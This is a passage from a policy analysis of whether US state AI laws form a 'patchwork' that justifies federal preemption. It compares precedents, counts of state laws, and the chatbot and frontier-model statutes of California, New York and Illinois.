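The airline law is the clearest precedent for removing state rules without adding federal ones. Bullock names one other precedent, the 1998 law on internet taxes that Thierer used as a model for the AI moratorium. Both laws covered narrow subjects that Congress understood well. The airline law did not affect state rules on airport zoning or lost luggage, and Bullock thinks a ban on enforcing any state law about airplanes would have been "totally out of the question in 1978". The moratorium, by contrast, would have covered nearly every state law specifically about AI.

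Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that a deal is most likely after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are entrenched, when companies fear additional state laws more than a single federal one. When California limited car emissions in the 1960s, carmakers opposed the rules and then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering rules of their own.

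Congress can also act quickly against a single state, as it did when it overrode Vermont's labelling law less than a month after the law took effect. But many experts thought that law was misguided, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025 that Colorado's AI law was an outlier open to reasonable criticism, but that other states were not copying it. California and New York had not yet enacted their laws on frontier developers.

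This record supports Trump's side more than the objectors usually admit. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal rules is strongest for AI model development, which is a national business and raises national security questions. They also warn supporters of preemption that a single federal regulator can hold an industry back, as critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done. Bullock accepts that past practice does not settle the matter, because Congress now finds it harder to pass a series of narrow laws and bad early regulation can be difficult to undo.

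### States as testing grounds

Opponents of preemption have long repeated Justice Louis Brandeis's description of the states as laboratories of democracy, which is almost a century old. They mean that states can try different rules, and other states or Congress can copy the ones that work. The state legislators' letter added that states might "respond in real time" to a fast-changing technology, and Sanders and Schneier thought the states' advantage was "speed and locality".

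Bullock makes a stronger version of the argument using the history of electricity. Homes began to use electricity in the 1880s, and cities regulated it first. States took over from 1907, and Congress stepped in only in 1935, after courts had ruled that states could not regulate sales across state lines. Nobody could have worked out that division of authority in the first few years, because long-distance transmission had not yet changed the industry. A ban on state electricity laws then would have left the federal government licensing electricians. Bullock adds that even a three-year ban is long for AI, since ChatGPT was not yet public three years before he wrote.

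Supporters of a single federal standard usually reply that one large state can end up setting the rules for everyone. Thierer told Congress that the idea of states as laboratories fails in that case. Lawfare adds that developers do not carry out a separate training run for each state because a run can cost millions or even billions of dollars.

That argument is good against state rules on how developers train models, but much weaker against rules on how people use them. Florida could ban AI therapy, and Missouri could punish deepfake pornography, without changing what a chatbot tells someone in Ohio. Hawley and DeSantis mostly defended laws on use. California's SB 53 falls in between, since it applies to developers but mainly requires disclosure.

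### What the industry asked for first

Some critics doubted that AI companies wanted a federal standard. *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues that if state laws were an existential threat, companies would have offered to accept serious federal rules in exchange for preemption. Instead, the industry's advocates began by seeking a ten-year ban on state laws without offering to accept any federal rules in return. When that failed, many of them cheered Trump's executive order.

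The essay finds a precedent in online privacy. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a bill that would have overridden state privacy laws and limited what data companies could collect. Advertisers had spent years asking for a federal privacy law, but they opposed those limits. Technology companies objected to letting individuals sue and to exemptions for some state laws. The full House never voted on the bill.

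The essay also points out that venture capital investment in American AI start-ups rose 85% in 2025, to $211 billion. This is weaker evidence, because investment might have risen even faster without state laws.

AI companies did not all want the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium in June 2025. He called its motives "understandable" but the ban "far too blunt an instrument", and warned that without a federal plan it would be "the worst of both worlds", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. Amodei wanted a national law requiring developers to disclose how they test their models and manage risks, and was willing to let it supersede state laws.

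An opening demand also doesn't show what a negotiator would eventually accept. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reports that late in the fight over the defence bill, Nathan Leamer endorsed a federal framework that would have seemed too expansive six months earlier. Leamer runs a group with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. But he endorsed the framework only after the Senate had rejected the moratorium, so the critics could reasonably credit pressure from the states.

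### Who would accept a federal floor

Several objectors would welcome a federal law that set only minimum standards, which states could exceed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked congressional leaders for "a floor, not a ceiling" in a letter on 21 November (California Attorney General (2025)). EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, said Congress could set a national standard "without taking away state authority" (EPIC, *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025)). More than 200 organisations, including EPIC, asked for both federal protections and continued state leadership in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, wants a federal floor for dangers such as threats to national security (Weinberg, *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature,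 not a bug*).

Third Way and Amodei would let a serious federal law replace state rules on developers. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, preferred to keep state laws at least until a national standard was in place, Roll Call reported. The 36 attorneys general offered to work with Congress on federal standards. The National Conference of State Legislatures rejected "any effort to override" state AI laws, by order or by statute, and called for "partnership, not preemption" (S&P Global (2025)). A federal minimum standard would at least leave stricter state laws in place.

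Trahan adopted the idea in November 2026, and her summary of the revised FRONTIER Act calls it "floor preemption". Somebody would still have to decide which state laws protect people more than the federal law does. That could be difficult if a state required fewer reports than the federal law but punished violations more heavily.

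## How accurate the patchwork claim is

Whether state AI laws form a patchwork depends on how many there are, what they require of companies, whether one company can comply with them all, and how much that costs. There are good counts of the laws and several careful comparisons of their terms, but hardly any evidence on cost.

### Bills and laws

Three days after Trump's post, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for its clients, published *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). It counted 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures that year, of which 136, or 12%, had become law. In 2024, states enacted 99 of 635.

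Nearly nine in ten bills of the kind that the White House counted as a patchwork had not become law. AI bills passed at about the same rate as other state bills, fewer than 15% of which pass on average, according to MultiState. The firm's count of 136 laws also includes many measures that most people wouldn't call regulation of AI companies, such as budget items, study committees, laws on driverless cars, and "right to compute" laws, which limit the government's power to restrict AI.

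Other trackers give different totals for 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 AI laws in 46 states, plus 37 on data centres. The gap is partly because MultiState stopped counting in November, when seven legislatures were still in session and Governor Hochul had not yet signed New York's RAISE Act, while the university's count covers the whole year. MultiState also counts New York's paired bills as one. Late signings probably don't explain all 23 extra laws, so the two trackers must also define an AI law somewhat differently.

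The broadest and narrowest definitions of a state AI law produce very different counts. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the year's total at roughly 100 laws in 38 states. A much broader database at Vanderbilt University already had 219 by August, while a tracker that covers only general rules for private organisations had six by July.

### What the laws require

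According to MultiState, 110 of the 136 laws put no mandate on private developers or deployers. Of those, 65 cover deepfakes, and most of these punish people who make or spread the images. Another 19 bind only government bodies; one in California, for example, requires police to disclose when AI wrote a report. The rest impose no duties on anyone.

That leaves 26 laws with a private-sector mandate, and most of them are narrow:

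| | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly on developers | 4 | 6 |
| On deployers | 1 | 15 |

The four broad developer laws include California's SB 53 and a Texas law against using AI to encourage self-harm or crime. The six narrow ones cover companion chatbots and chatbots that pose as health professionals. The only broad deployer law extended an existing Utah rule on telling customers when they are dealing with AI. Of the 15 narrow deployer laws, five concern health care and one requires food delivery platforms in California to let customers reach a human. Legislators introduced about a dozen bills resembling Colorado's 2024 law, but none became law. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it.

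The 26 laws come from 13 states, and California passed eight. The legislatures of the other 37 states added no private-sector mandate on AI that year. The count of 26 slightly understates what companies must do, because a few of the deepfake laws also bind websites. Texas, for example, gives sites 72 hours to take down a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request.

Several of the narrow laws also impose nearly the same rule. Maryland and Nebraska bar health insurers from denying care based solely on an algorithm, and Texas bars reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial at all. An insurer that has a clinician make every denial would satisfy the central rule in all three states, though Maryland also requires performance reviews.

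*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, uses data from MultiState and the National Conference of State Legislatures to sort 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 by subject. Only 33 of them, from 12 states, placed specific rules on developers or deployers. MultiState's list includes 13 states for 2025 alone, so Hayden must have classified some laws differently.

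Hayden concludes that the states are moving towards a consensus, and rejects Sacks's description of fifty states going in fifty directions. That conclusion goes further than the data, because legislatures can share a worry about chatbots and still write different duties into law. Hayden admits in the memo that the laws' definitions and wording vary, and writes that the findings "need not repudiate the call for a federal AI standard". The institute opposes the broad preemption that technology lobbyists have sought. It prefers Senator Blackburn's bill, which would let states protect children and consumers more strongly than federal law does.

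Supporters of preemption often blame Democratic states for the patchwork. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, used the Vanderbilt database to try to rebut this. Its paper *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) found that 136 of the 219 laws, or 62%, came from states that Trump won in 2024. (The match with MultiState's national total is a coincidence.) California ranked only 12th.

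But the data ended on 11 August, before California's governor had signed most of that year's AI laws. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, covers 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies. Adding California's laws lowered the Republican-sponsored share of its enacted bills from about three quarters to about 41%. The lower figure is provisional, because the report's 20 enacted laws with direct duties for industry included nine still awaiting a governor's decision. Two California bills that it counts as enacted were vetoed, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026).

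The number of laws also doesn't show how much each party regulates companies. According to Gluck and colleagues, Republican bills often dealt with liability protections or the government's own use of AI, while Democratic bills tended to focus on transparency and consumer protection. Republican states pass many AI laws, but much of what they passed in 2025 required little of AI companies.

### One chatbot, many states

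Two laws conflict outright if one forbids what the other requires. More often they set different requirements, and a company can comply with both by following the stricter rule on each point. Companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing personal relationship with the user, are a good test because many states now regulate them.

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's, SB 243, on 1 January 2026. Both require operators to disclose that the chatbot is not human and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide. New York requires a reminder every three hours for all users, while California requires it only for minors. California also requires measures to keep sexual content from minors. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that California requires annual reports from July 2027 and New York requires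 none. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, whereas California lets injured users sue.

An operator can comply with both states' laws by reminding every user every three hours, applying California's protections for minors and filing California's report. Neither state requires operators to verify ages, according to a February table from AVPA (2026), the trade body for companies that sell age checks. California's protections for minors apply when the operator actually knows that a user is a minor.

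Some of the laws passed in 2026 require age checks. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares twelve states and finds three approaches. Some states require operators to verify or estimate a user's age before applying the rules for minors. Others apply those rules when the operator knows or should reasonably believe that the user is a minor. A third group protects all users alike, so operators don't need to check ages.

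A company could meet the strictest of these laws by checking everyone's age, which California and New York don't require but don't forbid. Adults across the country would then have to prove their age because one state required it. The company could instead check only users in that state, but it would have to run two versions of its sign-up process. So the laws are compatible, but this is a fair example of Thierer's complaint about one state setting the rules for everyone. That state may well be conservative, since Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age verification.

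No single state is the strictest on everything. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the crisis protocol to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington extend it to eating disorders. An operator has to put together its own national standard from several statutes and revise it whenever a state adds a requirement. The laws also differ in how closely they prescribe the wording and format of notices, which could force a company to show different notices in different states.

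Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that a business that licenses a chatbot from another company may also have little control over how the product works, even though the law may hold the business responsible.

### One frontier model, three states

California, New York and Illinois have laws on developers of frontier models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They share a definition of catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds as Obernolte and Trahan's draft. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) estimates that only a few companies currently qualify.

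Large developers in each state must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model. The main differences are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with risk plans and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
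| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Ownership statement | No | At least every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules for frontier developers | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

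A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours, hires an auditor every year and runs the whistleblower system Illinois requires would meet the main requirements of all three laws. It would still have to deal with three agencies and pay fees in New York and Illinois. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a single approach to complying with California and New York as feasible if developers track the differences.

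Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws form a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden call the Illinois law part of "an emerging patchwork", but their comparison slightly exaggerates the differences because it uses thresholds that New York had dropped in March.

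The two states' laws used to differ more. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required annual audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version became law on 27 March 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the earlier differences had raised concerns about a patchwork.

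When Trump posted, SB 53 was the only frontier AI law, and it was not yet in force, so there were no two such laws that could conflict. But the bill on Hochul's desk was quite different from SB 53, and it was reasonable to worry about more states going their own way. New York later removed most of the differences without action by Congress. Even the original New York bill would not have contradicted California's law, although the bill's ban on risky releases was much stricter.

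The three existing state laws could still become less alike. New York's financial regulator can add reporting duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, also describes proposed legislation in Michigan that would require audits and in Massachusetts that would not. All three existing laws let developers meet certain duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own, so a standard without such audits would leave the Illinois audit requirement in place unless Congress also preempted it.

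### What compliance costs

No one appears to have published an estimate of what differences among state AI laws cost companies. The job-loss estimate that Evans and Langworthy cited against Colorado's law does not measure compliance costs, and it covers only one state.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, reviewed the year's state legislation on 1 December 2026. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) summarises the association's view that inconsistent definitions and duties "can increase compliance costs". That is surely right, but the announcement gives no figure for the increase.

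A useful estimate would compare the cost of obeying several state laws with the cost of obeying one equally strict federal law. Without that comparison, it would combine the cost of regulation itself with the added cost of differences between state laws, and only the added cost supports Trump's complaint about 50 regimes.

The best reply to the low counts is that fewer than 50 laws can still cause a company problems. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the start-up advocacy group Engine, argues that start-ups struggle less with any one rule than with the differences between rules, because each additional state where a company has users may bring its own duties. It also matters which states pass the laws. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), and few companies could stay out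 of all three. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks inaction in 37 states settles the matter, but it applies better to some companies than to others. The frontier laws put their heaviest duties on companies that can easily pay for an auditor and extra filings. Chatbot laws are harder on small firms. The exemptions MultiState lists depend on a chatbot's purpose, such as customer service, not its operator's size. A start-up with a companion app might need legal advice on a dozen statutes even if one design satisfies them all.

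### Fewer laws in 2026, but more on chatbots

States had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, according to Brennen, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting such laws fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, although ten of the states without a new AI law were still in session. Brennen thinks Trump's executive order may have discouraged some states from legislating, but found no clear pattern by party or by the amount of broadband money at stake.

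Legislators had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states, by Engine's count. Counting bills, as the White House did, made the patchwork appear to have grown considerably in a year when states were passing fewer laws.

Fourteen of the laws passed by July regulate companion chatbots or similar products, compared with two companion chatbot laws in all of 2025. Eight came from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. At least six others restrict how health insurers use AI.

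Trump's complaint was more accurate for chatbot companies in the summer of 2026 than when he made it, because many more states had rules that applied to their products. Most of the new laws built on California's and New York's, which limits how much they differ. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) still describes "a complex and increasingly fragmented compliance landscape", but it bases this on about 126 bills in 37 states, most of which had not become law by July.

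No full-year total for 2026 seems to have appeared by early December, when New York University's centre usually publishes one. The total will be higher than the July figure because Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law five days after that count, and California, which had not yet enacted any AI laws that year, later passed several on chatbots and digital replicas.
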